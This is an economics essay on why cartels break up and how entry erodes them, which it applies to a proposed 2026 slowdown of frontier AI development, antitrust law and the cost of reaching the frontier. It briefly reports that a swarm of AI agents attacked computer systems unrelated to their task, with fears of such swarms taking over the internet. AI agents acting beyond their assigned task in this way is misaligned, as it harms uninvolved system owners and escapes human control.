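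Entry can also lead firms to form a cartel. Many cartels began when prices were falling, and according to the survey, new competitors had often caused the fall.

### Death by antitrust

Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that the United States or the European Union had convicted since 1990 and found that they lasted 8.1 years on average. The study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, appeared in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2011.

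| Immediate cause of breakup | Cartels | Average life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation prompted by whistleblowers or other sources | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member's application for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Investigation of another cartel | 13 | 8.8 |
| Growth of outside firms | 7 | 6.4 |
| Complaint by a customer | 7 | 4.0 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Only thirteen cartels clearly collapsed before the authorities intervened, and outsiders were the main cause of seven of those collapses. Three of the seven, the vitamin B1, B2 and B6 cartels, lost their markets to Chinese exporters. China's share of world vitamin B6 sales rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993.

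Entry may also have weakened some of the cartels that the authorities ended. The French company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to cartels in methionine and in methylglucamine, another chemical. When it was already in trouble over vitamins, it told the authorities about the methionine cartel in return for lenient treatment but kept quiet about methylglucamine. After Monsanto's entry, the methionine cartel no longer had much effect on the price, while the two members of the methylglucamine cartel still controlled the entire world market. Monsanto's entry had made the methionine cartel hardly worth protecting, but the table counts such a case as an investigation that followed from another cartel.

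The study then estimates how various features of a cartel change its hazard, which is the chance that it ends this year if it has survived until now. It assumes that each feature multiplies the hazard by a fixed amount:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

Here h₀(t) is the hazard that all cartels share at age t, the x's describe the cartel and its circumstances, and the β's measure how much each feature matters. A hazard ratio of 2 means that a feature doubles the hazard.

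The study estimates separate hazards for two kinds of ending. "Death by antitrust" covers cartels that the authorities broke up without a voluntary confession. "Natural death" covers all other endings, including those in which a member applied for amnesty, since a firm usually confesses when the cartel is no longer worth much to it. When estimating the hazard of natural death, the study treats cartels that died by antitrust as still alive when last observed.

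| Feature | Hazard ratio, antitrust death | Hazard ratio, natural death |
|---|---|---|
| Years after 1995, when enforcement became tougher | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Help from a trade association | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Retaliation against members that cheated | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| A scheme to compensate members that undersold | not estimated | 0.14 |
| Action to exclude outsiders | not estimated | 2.2 (uncertain) |
| One more member | 1.03 (uncertain) | 0.94 (uncertain) |

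Trade associations help a cartel's members settle disputes, but they also leave records that prosecutors can find. Cartels that had to punish their members were more likely to collapse, which suggests punishment was usually a sign of serious disagreement.

None of these estimates isolates the effect of entry. More than half of the natural deaths were amnesty applications, and the seven cartels that lost out to growing rivals are too few to analyse separately. The estimate for cartels that acted to exclude outsiders comes closest. Its ratio of 2.2 means that these cartels were more likely to break up, although Levenstein and Suslow write that they were somewhat less likely to. In some versions of the estimate, the ratio is higher and statistically clearer. Cartels probably act against outsiders mainly when they are already under threat, so the estimate does not mean that exclusion backfires.

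The number of members made no clear difference to how long cartels lasted. In older American data, 64% of cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of smaller ones. This seems to contradict the theory that collusion becomes harder as the number of firms grows, but large cartels often had a trade association to hold them together, and a cartel that lasts longer has more time to gain members.

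Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015) extended the evidence to 524 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. Many consisted of small local firms that rigged bids for construction work, unlike the multinationals in the earlier study. The cartels lasted 6.15 years on average, so the usual figure of five or six years does not depend on the kind of cartel. Because the records do not include the causes of breakup, they cannot show how often entry was responsible.

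In the American data, cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high, as we would expect if firms then cared less about future profit. How much firms care about future profit makes no difference in the simplest model of free entry, so this result suggests that entry was slow or difficult in many of these markets. The conclusion is tentative because the 2010 study found no effect of market interest rates. In that study, cartels were about three times as likely to break up on their own when a member could not cover its interest payments.

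### Cartels whose members come and go

Havell (2015) found that cartels that took in many new members lasted longer, the opposite of what we would expect if newcomers destabilised them. The doctoral thesis, *Membership, Stability and Internal Institutions in European Cartels*, covers 91 cartels that the European Commission fined between 2001 and 2011. The Commission bases each fine on how long the firm took part, so its decisions give the dates each firm joined and left. Of the 478 firms, 133 joined after the cartel had started and 97 left before it ended, and most of them were small.

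The citric acid cartel, for example, absorbed an entrant smoothly. In March 1991 the four largest European producers assigned 5% of the world market to Cerestar, a recent entrant that did not know the cartel existed. They explained the arrangement to its manager in February 1992, and in May Cerestar formally agreed to its share, which was about what it was already selling.

Havell finds that cartels whose membership never changed were 82% more likely to break up at any given time than cartels whose membership changed. This suggests that a changing membership is a sign of strength, because a firm can safely leave only if the cartel will survive without it, and outsiders will want to join only if the cartel is working. The finding counts against the other explanation Havell considers, that a changing membership is a sign of weakness because a well-run cartel would keep its members and deter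 newcomers.

That figure is too high, because a cartel that lasts twenty years has more time to gain and lose members than one that lasts two. Havell therefore also measured the share of a cartel's life during which the average member belonged to it. On this measure, a cartel whose membership never changed was 25% more likely to break up than an average one. A third method, which used the dates for individual firms, gave 26%.

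These corrections probably do not solve the whole problem. A cartel that collapses in its second year has had little time to change its membership, so it will usually look stable by any of the three measures. The 2010 study has a similar weakness because it records whether a cartel ever used a compensation scheme, and long-lived cartels had more time to introduce one. Half of the firms that left early did so within about nine months of their cartel's end, so some departures may have been the start of the collapse.

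Havell's result is also weak evidence about new firms entering the market, because a firm that joins a cartel may have been in the industry for decades, and the Commission's decisions rarely describe the firms that stayed outside. Those outside firms could do a cartel great damage. Havell reports that Chinese producers' share of world folic acid output rose from less than 3% to more than a third in two years. ADM refused to join the vitamin B2 cartel, although it was colluding with some of the same companies in other products. The members started a price war against it, but it still took a very large share of the market. A cartel may therefore cope well with small firms that join and leave, but still fail when a large, efficient producer prefers to compete.

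### Cartels that nobody caught

Most recent evidence comes from cartels that the authorities caught, and these may differ from the rest. Havell cites an estimate that the European Commission discovers between 10% and 20% of active cartels each year. Suppose the true figure is 15% and there are two hundred cartels. Suppose also that entry would destroy half of them after two years, and the other half would last ten years.

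| | Entry would end it after 2 years | Would last 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cartels | 100 | 100 |
| Caught while active | 28 | 80 |
| Share of all cartels | 50% | 50% |
| Share of caught cartels | 26% | 74% |

A researcher who studied only the caught cartels would conclude that three-quarters were durable. The records would also list the authorities as the cause of all 108 breakups, even though entry was about to destroy 28 of those cartels. Samples of convicted cartels are therefore likely to understate how often entry ends collusion.

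Case studies, by contrast, may overstate how often entry ends a cartel. Researchers prefer industries with good records and long or eventful histories, and outsiders have more time to enter when a cartel lasts longer. The true share of cartels that end because of entry could therefore lie between the two estimates at the start of this section, but there is no way to check.

Countries that once allowed cartels offer a partial solution, because firms there had less reason to hide them. Havell describes a study of cartels that registered with the Finnish government between 1951 and 1990. The study estimated a breakdown rate of 10%, which implies an average life of about ten years if the rate is yearly. It also estimated that about 90% of Finnish industries eventually had a cartel.

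Even a complete list of cartels would leave out those that firms decided not to form because they expected entry to ruin them. Levenstein and Suslow point out that firms in industries with low entry barriers may decide not to collude for this reason. If so, entry would prevent a great deal of collusion without appearing in any list of cartel breakdowns.

### OPEC and shale oil

The survey also leaves out government-run cartels, because they have political as well as commercial aims. The best known is the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which five oil-producing states founded in 1960. Its recent history shows what can happen when a new technology makes entry easier.

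Between 2011 and 2013 oil sold for about $110 a barrel, many times what it cost to produce in Saudi Arabia. American companies had learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways through the rock and cracking it with high-pressure water. Shale oil cost much more to produce per barrel than Saudi oil, but a company could start small. A well typically cost less than $10 million and could produce within months, whereas a large offshore field can take billions of dollars and most of a decade to develop.

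American crude output rose from 5.5 million barrels a day in 2010 to 8.8 million in 2014. The price held up at first, partly because war in Libya and sanctions on Iran kept other oil off the market. The price fell steeply in the second half of 2014, as Libyan exports recovered and demand grew more slowly than expected.

In November 2014 OPEC decided not to cut its output. A cut would have supported the price but left more of the market to the shale companies. The price fell from $115 in June 2014 to below $30 in January 2016. The number of rigs drilling for oil in the United States fell from about 1,600 to just over 300, and more than a hundred North American producers went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

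American output nevertheless fell by only about a tenth from its peak. Many companies had sold their oil in advance at the earlier, higher prices, which protected them for a time. The survivors drilled faster and negotiated lower prices from their suppliers. Bankruptcy also left the wells and drilling rights in place for new owners, much as the Sugar Trust's rivals left working refineries behind. People in the industry still knew how to drill, even when low prices stopped companies from doing so.

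The exporters were losing far too much revenue, and in late 2016 they changed policy. OPEC agreed to cut output by about 1.2 million barrels a day, and eleven other countries, led by Russia, promised to cut almost 0.6 million more. The wider group, which became known as OPEC+, brought in large outside producers whose governments could promise cuts. The shale industry consisted of many private companies, which American antitrust law barred from joining an agreement on output.

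Shale companies benefited from the cuts without making any. By 2019 the United States was producing 12.3 million barrels a day, more than twice as much as in 2010. In March 2020, as the pandemic reduced demand, Russia refused to make deeper cuts and Saudi Arabia responded with a price war. The price war lasted about a month before OPEC+ agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day, its largest cut ever.

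OPEC+ made further cuts in 2022 and 2023, while production grew in the United States, Brazil and Guyana. In April 2025 eight of its members began to restore output, and by September they had reversed cuts of 2.2 million barrels a day. At the end of 2025 the oil price was a little above $60 a barrel, and American output was close to a record, at more than 13 million barrels a day. In a study of cartel duration, OPEC would count as a survivor throughout this period, although outsiders had taken much of the market's growth and helped to lower the price.

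## Is a coordinated AI slowdown a restraint of the same kind?

The cartels described so far limited what their members sold or charged. In September 2026 the leaders of four AI companies endorsed a limit on how fast their products improve. An agreement to slow down would restrain competition much as a pact to cut research does, and it could attract entrants for similar reasons. But the companies have announced no such agreement, and an entrant in AI could also do harm that a new potash mine could not.

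### What the companies have said and done

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier AI developers improve their models' capabilities. Frontier developers are companies that can train general-purpose models about as capable as the best that exist.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a slowdown. AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and progress could outrun people's ability to control the results. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

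He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

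*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, replied "Dario is right" within an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed an hour and a half later that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work, and nobody had yet settled what "slow" meant.

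*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It would block them from training or deploying more capable models without matching gains in safety.

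| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Work has begun |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment |
| Delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model | Under way |
| Pause in Anthropic's general release of new frontier models | In force until its filters against misuse improve |
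| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers | Proposal |
| Legal limits on capability without matching safety | Proposal |
| Common limit on progress among companies | Proposal, with no public terms |
| Coordination with China on pace | Proposal, though Washington has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. But evaluators alone do not limit how fast a company may improve its models.

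So the only slowdown with definite terms is Anthropic's own. A company that slows down regardless of what its rivals do is not colluding. If its rivals slowed down too, and each company stayed slow only because the others did, that would be tacit collusion, but outsiders would find it hard to detect.

### The lawsuit

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for alleged collusion in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs allege the companies coordinated mainly through the statements of 12 September. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not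 to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to an agreement among rivals to slow down, which they say gives subscribers less for their money.

To win under the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, the subscribers would have to prove three things. The first is that the companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that for a case to proceed, plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement and not just similar behaviour. The second is that the agreement restrained competition unreasonably. Courts condemn price-fixing outright, but they usually judge less familiar arrangements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against any benefits to it. The third is that the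 subscribers lost something as a result of the restraint.

Proving an agreement looks difficult. The four leaders named no rate of progress, starting date or penalty, and Amodei described coordination in his essay as still needing the government's help. The plaintiffs can point to Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin, but he was talking about giving the public confidence in AI safety, which a company can work on alone. Proving a loss may be even harder, because the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good the models would otherwise have been.

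When Huamani reported the filing, the companies had not commented and the court had not ruled on anything. The case therefore shows only that a public call to slow down can lead to a lawsuit.

If the plaintiffs did prove an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. A restraint can also be illegal without raising prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard, which their cars met.

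### The search for an exemption

Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). After 12 September the idea met more resistance. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

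No exemption seems to have become law since. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts whether companies that agreed to slow down for safety should get one. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Justice Department, for instance, can tell companies in advance, through a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

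Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do together. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes already give them more room for joint safety work than people in the debate suggest. Sharing a method for testing models carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to train the next model.

### How the economics applies

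Suppose the four companies did agree on a slower pace. The table compares that agreement with an ordinary price cartel.

| | Price cartel | Coordinated slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| What the members restrain | Price or output | The rate at which models improve |
| Members | Some or all of the sellers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI |
| What they gain | A higher margin | Lower spending on the race, and longer use of each model |
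| How a member cheats | It sells below the agreed price | It trains or uses a stronger model sooner than agreed |
| What an outsider gains | Sales at or just below the cartel's price | Time to catch up, and then a share of the market |
| What counts as entry | A new firm pays K and starts selling | A developer trains a model about as good as the best |
| Collapse | A price war | A return to racing |

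A coordinated AI slowdown most closely resembles the pact to cut research in the earlier example. That pact raised its four members' profits, but it also made room for three more firms because it ended the research spending that had kept them out.

Entry here means becoming a frontier developer. An established AI company enters when it reaches the frontier, even if it has sold weaker models for years, but a company that builds an application on somebody else's model does not enter.

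The proposals also differ in whom they would bind. An agreement among the four companies would leave everyone else free to go faster. A law like the one Amodei outlined in November would bind any developer that reached the frontier in the United States, including a newcomer, but not developers in China. A law can also enforce a restraint without keeping new firms out. For example, new German potash mines continued to open after the state took over the cartel's quotas.

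### Profit and the chance to catch up

A price cartel attracts entrants by making the industry more profitable, but it does not make a factory cheaper to build. A coordinated AI slowdown could both raise the reward for reaching the frontier and make the frontier easier to reach.

The reward can rise even if prices do not. Suppose training a model costs €1.5 billion, and an outsider could earn €2 billion a year, before that cost, for as long as its model was among the best.

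| | Leaders race | Leaders halve their pace |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the model falls behind | 6 | 12 |
| Earnings in that time (€ million) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Gain or loss after training costs (€ million) | −500 | +500 |

If the leaders are g months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their former pace, an outsider still moving at that former pace catches up after g/(1 − s) months. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, says the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four months behind the American leaders. Parekh reports that Amodei puts China's lag at no more than six to twelve months in most cases.

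| Leaders' pace | Months to close a 4-month gap | Months to close a 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Never | Never |
| Three-quarters | 16 | 48 |
| Half | 8 | 24 |
| Full stop | 4 | 12 |

In every case, the leaders have lost exactly their original lead by the time the outsider catches up. A gentler slowdown only spreads that loss over more time. Amodei accepts this limit, and wrote in September that if democracies slowed by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would "pull ahead". But he also hoped that slowing down might give "an extra year or two" before models become dangerously capable. By his figures, the American companies could not gain that much time without losing their whole lead, unless China slowed as well or something else held it back.

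The calculation assumes that outsiders do not depend on the leaders. If they learn mainly by copying the leaders' models, a slowdown at the frontier slows them too. Falling training costs, however, would help them catch up sooner.

Profit and the chance to catch up also attract different entrants. A company enters only if it expects to recover its costs, but a government trying to match a rival's military or economic power may pay for a frontier model that never makes money. Cutting frontier developers' profits would therefore discourage the company but not the government.

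### Where the comparison breaks down

The stated aim of a slowdown is to prevent harm to people who may never buy an AI product. This aim does not change how an agreement would affect competition, but it does change how we should judge an entrant. A firm that undercuts a price cartel usually helps customers, although its entry costs may be wasteful. If a firm instead enters and develops AI faster than the agreed pace, it may give customers a better model but put everyone else at greater risk.

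Suppose a new frontier developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing damage worth €200 billion. Its expected harm is €200 million a year. The earlier formula for the effect of one more firm on society then needs another term, h, for that harm:

W′(n) = [π(n) − k] + n(P − c) × dq/dn − h.

A newcomer that earned €50 million a year after entry costs would find entry worthwhile, even though society would be €150 million worse off before counting any customers it took from others. Even with no customers, a developer could cause an accident or release a model that other people misuse, whereas an outsider to a price cartel affects no one if it has no customers.

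Courts could make the developer pay for the damage, but few companies could pay €200 billion. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

An entrant could also reduce the risk, so h may be negative. Anthropic was a late entrant, and Amodei says its founders believed that a careful developer could make the whole industry safer.

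A slowdown may lower prices, whereas a cartel raises them. If models improve more slowly, rival products may become more alike, and companies that can't win customers with a better model may offer a lower price. The companies would save money on training but might earn less from subscribers, so their profits could rise or fall. Fixing prices as well would remove that uncertainty, but nobody has proposed that.

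Firms could be more tempted to cheat on an AI slowdown than on a price cartel because the benefits of cheating may last. In the first example, four firms shared €100 million a year at a discount factor of 0.78. Keeping to the agreement was worth about €114 million to each firm, compared with €100 million from undercutting. This assumes that a firm earns nothing after it cheats. If cheating also gave it a lasting advantage worth €4 million a year, it would cheat. A lead in AI could be worth far more than that, especially if the stronger model helps to build the next one.

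Embedded evaluators could help by reporting a secret training run early. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they would be effective without government enforcement. Evaluators will depend on the companies if the companies pay them well, and will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs if they earn much less than the engineers beside them. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei gives as a precedent, can rely on the government to punish a bank that ignores them.

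### The dispute over motive

Doctorow thinks the companies fear competition more than they fear their products. Customers can switch chatbots with almost no effort or expense, and he says many of OpenAI's best customers moved to Claude after one major update. Each company therefore has to keep paying for new models to hold its position. A "non-aggression pact" would free them from this, but antitrust law forbids it and Chinese models would still compete with theirs. In Doctorow's view, the companies can use fear of superintelligence to ask the government for help with both problems.

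This is a good account of what the companies could gain, and it fits the economics of a research pact, but it does not establish why they want a slowdown. If a company sincerely feared its own models, it would face the same competitive pressure and would also want its rivals to slow down with it.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse". Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. In Karpf's view, Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

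The companies' best answer is the action each takes without waiting for the others. On the day of the first essay, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model for four months. Anthropic later delayed its next model, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

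A company that wanted only relief from competition would have little reason to go first, so these steps count in Anthropic's favour. How much they count depends on how much they hurt the company. The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and Anthropic can drop it at any time. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the November essay. This suggests that investors did not expect the measures to do it much damage, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against the company's interests.

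A company's response to an entrant that met every safety standard would be a better test of its motive. A company trying to protect its profits would want to keep that entrant out, while one worried about harm would have much less reason to object, unless it thought any additional rival would make the race harder to slow.

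## Does slowing the leaders make it cheaper to reach the frontier?

A slowdown gives outsiders time to catch up, but the extra time helps only if they can afford to train a model as good as the best. Matching a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year, because chips get cheaper and developers learn to train models with less computation. But the cost of matching the best model can still rise, because the best model keeps improving.

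According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), the compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to get the same performance for a tenth of the price. But by 2023, matching the leader meant matching GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million. So the cost of GPT-3's abilities fell by about two-thirds a year, while the cost of reaching the frontier multiplied by about 2.8 each year.

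Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of a given level of performance the "access effect", and the improvement in the model a given budget buys the "performance effect". They took both ideas from a 2020 paper about data. The biggest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, so outsiders can keep reaching last year's capabilities without ever catching up.

The exception is when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which the leaders had almost no room to improve and smaller developers could catch up. Pilz and colleagues were thinking of ceilings set by technology or by what users need. If the leaders agreed to slow down, they would be setting a ceiling themselves, with much the same effect.

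### A model of the cost

Let a be the factor by which efficiency gains cut the cost of a fixed capability each year. Let g be the factor by which the leaders' progress would raise the cost of matching them if nobody became more efficient. (In the previous section, g was a lead in months.) After t years,

cost of matching the best model = cost today × (g/a)^t.

Suppose a frontier training run costs $1 billion today and a is 6. The cost triples every year if g is 18 and halves every year if g is 3.

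Each step up in capability multiplies the compute a model needs, so if the leaders slow to a fraction s of their former pace, g falls from 18 to 18^s.

| Leaders' pace | g | Cost after 1 year ($ million) | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 |
| Three-quarters | 8.7 | 1,460 | 2,120 | 3,090 |
| Half | 4.2 | 707 | 500 | 354 |
| 38% | 3 | 500 | 250 | 125 |
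| Full stop | 1 | 167 | 28 | 4.6 |

The cost of reaching the frontier stops rising when g equals a, which happens here when the leaders slow to 62% of their former pace. A milder slowdown still makes the frontier much cheaper to reach than it would have been in a race, but an outsider that could not afford it at the start still can't. If the leaders stopped completely for three years, thousands of companies could then afford a model as good as today's best.

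### Measuring a and g

The value of 6 for a comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. The estimates of k use three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

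The same formula gives a value for g, although Ho and colleagues do not calculate it. The best score rose by 0.55 a year. Without better methods, that would have taken e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26 times as much compute each year. Dividing 26 by 6 gives about 4.5, which is roughly the factor by which the leaders' use of compute was growing each year. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so the cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The tripling in the table is therefore close to the growth in cost up to 2025.

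The estimate of a is very uncertain. It ranges from 1 to 50 across the three Llama families, and a different way of choosing the best models gives a central value of 9. But an error in k pushes a and g in the same direction, so we know more about the pace at which costs stop rising than about a or g separately. That pace is 0.297/0.55, or 54% of the former pace, and the central estimates for the three families range from 47% to 73%. Cheaper chips raise the average figure to about 65%.

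### What Anthropic disclosed

Figures from Anthropic make entry look cheaper. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits better algorithms and thinks outsiders have usually overestimated the compute.

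If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. That is not much more than GPT-4 reportedly cost in 2023.

The disclosure also suggests that the leaders' compute has grown more slowly than the earlier data implied. Pilz and colleagues describe GPT-4 as the first model to use more than 10²⁵ operations. If a developer could advance the frontier three years later with less than ten times as much compute, growth up to that model was less than a factor of 2.2 a year, compared with the 4.5 above. With a at 6, g would then be below 13, and a slowdown to 70% of the former pace would be enough to stop the cost from rising.

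"Most" models may not include the strongest ones. backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that the figure covers the later stages of training. But Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that Fable 5.0 might have needed three times that many, and that methods developed since then would train a model of the same quality with 10²⁶.

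The other reason is that only a developer that knows Anthropic's methods can build such a model for $140 million. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals. He can't be sure, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret.

### Do outsiders get the efficiency gains?

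In the model, a is the same for everyone. This was more realistic when developers published their methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but gave almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Since then, outsiders have had to rely on leaks, hiring the leaders' employees and making the same discoveries themselves.

The leaders think their secrets are valuable. When the research organisation METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's explanation that the material "could accelerate other AI developers".

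Secrecy delays outsiders more than it stops them. Suppose only half of each year's progress reaches them, so that their costs fall by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, a year instead of 6. If the frontier stood still, the cost of a $1 billion model would take two years instead of one to fall to $167 million. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which secret improvements slow developers with small budgets, but they still catch up in the long run as long as the field shares some of its progress.

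Even a leading company can take a while to benefit from a rival's idea. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist compares how fast OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have improved. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that the same advance caused Anthropic's speedup about a year later, although many people credit the AI agents that now help Anthropic's researchers. If nostalgebraist is right, a smaller developer might have to wait even longer.

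Outsiders with little compute may also not gain much from the leaders' methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Other innovations they found in the literature added less than another factor of ten.

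Most of the remaining gain came from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

A gain of 22,000 times over eleven years is about 2.5 times a year, whereas the gain of less than 100 times at small scale is at most 1.5 times a year. The evidence is indirect, because the largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate to larger ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 figure, had found this kind of progress negligible.

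A well-funded entrant that trains at the same scale as the leaders would get the full benefit of any method it knew. In the last row of the first table, however, the cost falls from $1 billion to $4.6 million because the training run itself becomes 216 times smaller. Many of the best methods might work less well at that size, so the later figures in that row are probably too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests they might not be if compute stayed scarce for a long time, because researchers might then put more effort into making small training runs work better, as university labs already do.

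### Would a slowdown slow the efficiency gains too?

The leaders make many of the discoveries that cut training costs, so a slowdown could reduce a as well as g. If a year's progress in both took two years instead, g would fall from 18 to 4.2 and a from 6 to 2.4, and the cost of reaching the frontier would still rise by a factor of 1.7 a year.

| Leaders' pace | Cost after 3 years if efficiency gains continue ($ million) | Cost after 3 years if they slow in proportion ($ million) |
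|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Three-quarters | 3,090 | 11,800 |
| Half | 354 | 5,200 |
| Full stop | 4.6 | 1,000 |

In the right-hand column, reaching the frontier never costs less than it does today. A slowdown still helps outsiders, because after three years at half pace they need $5.2 billion instead of $27 billion. But few of them have $5.2 billion.

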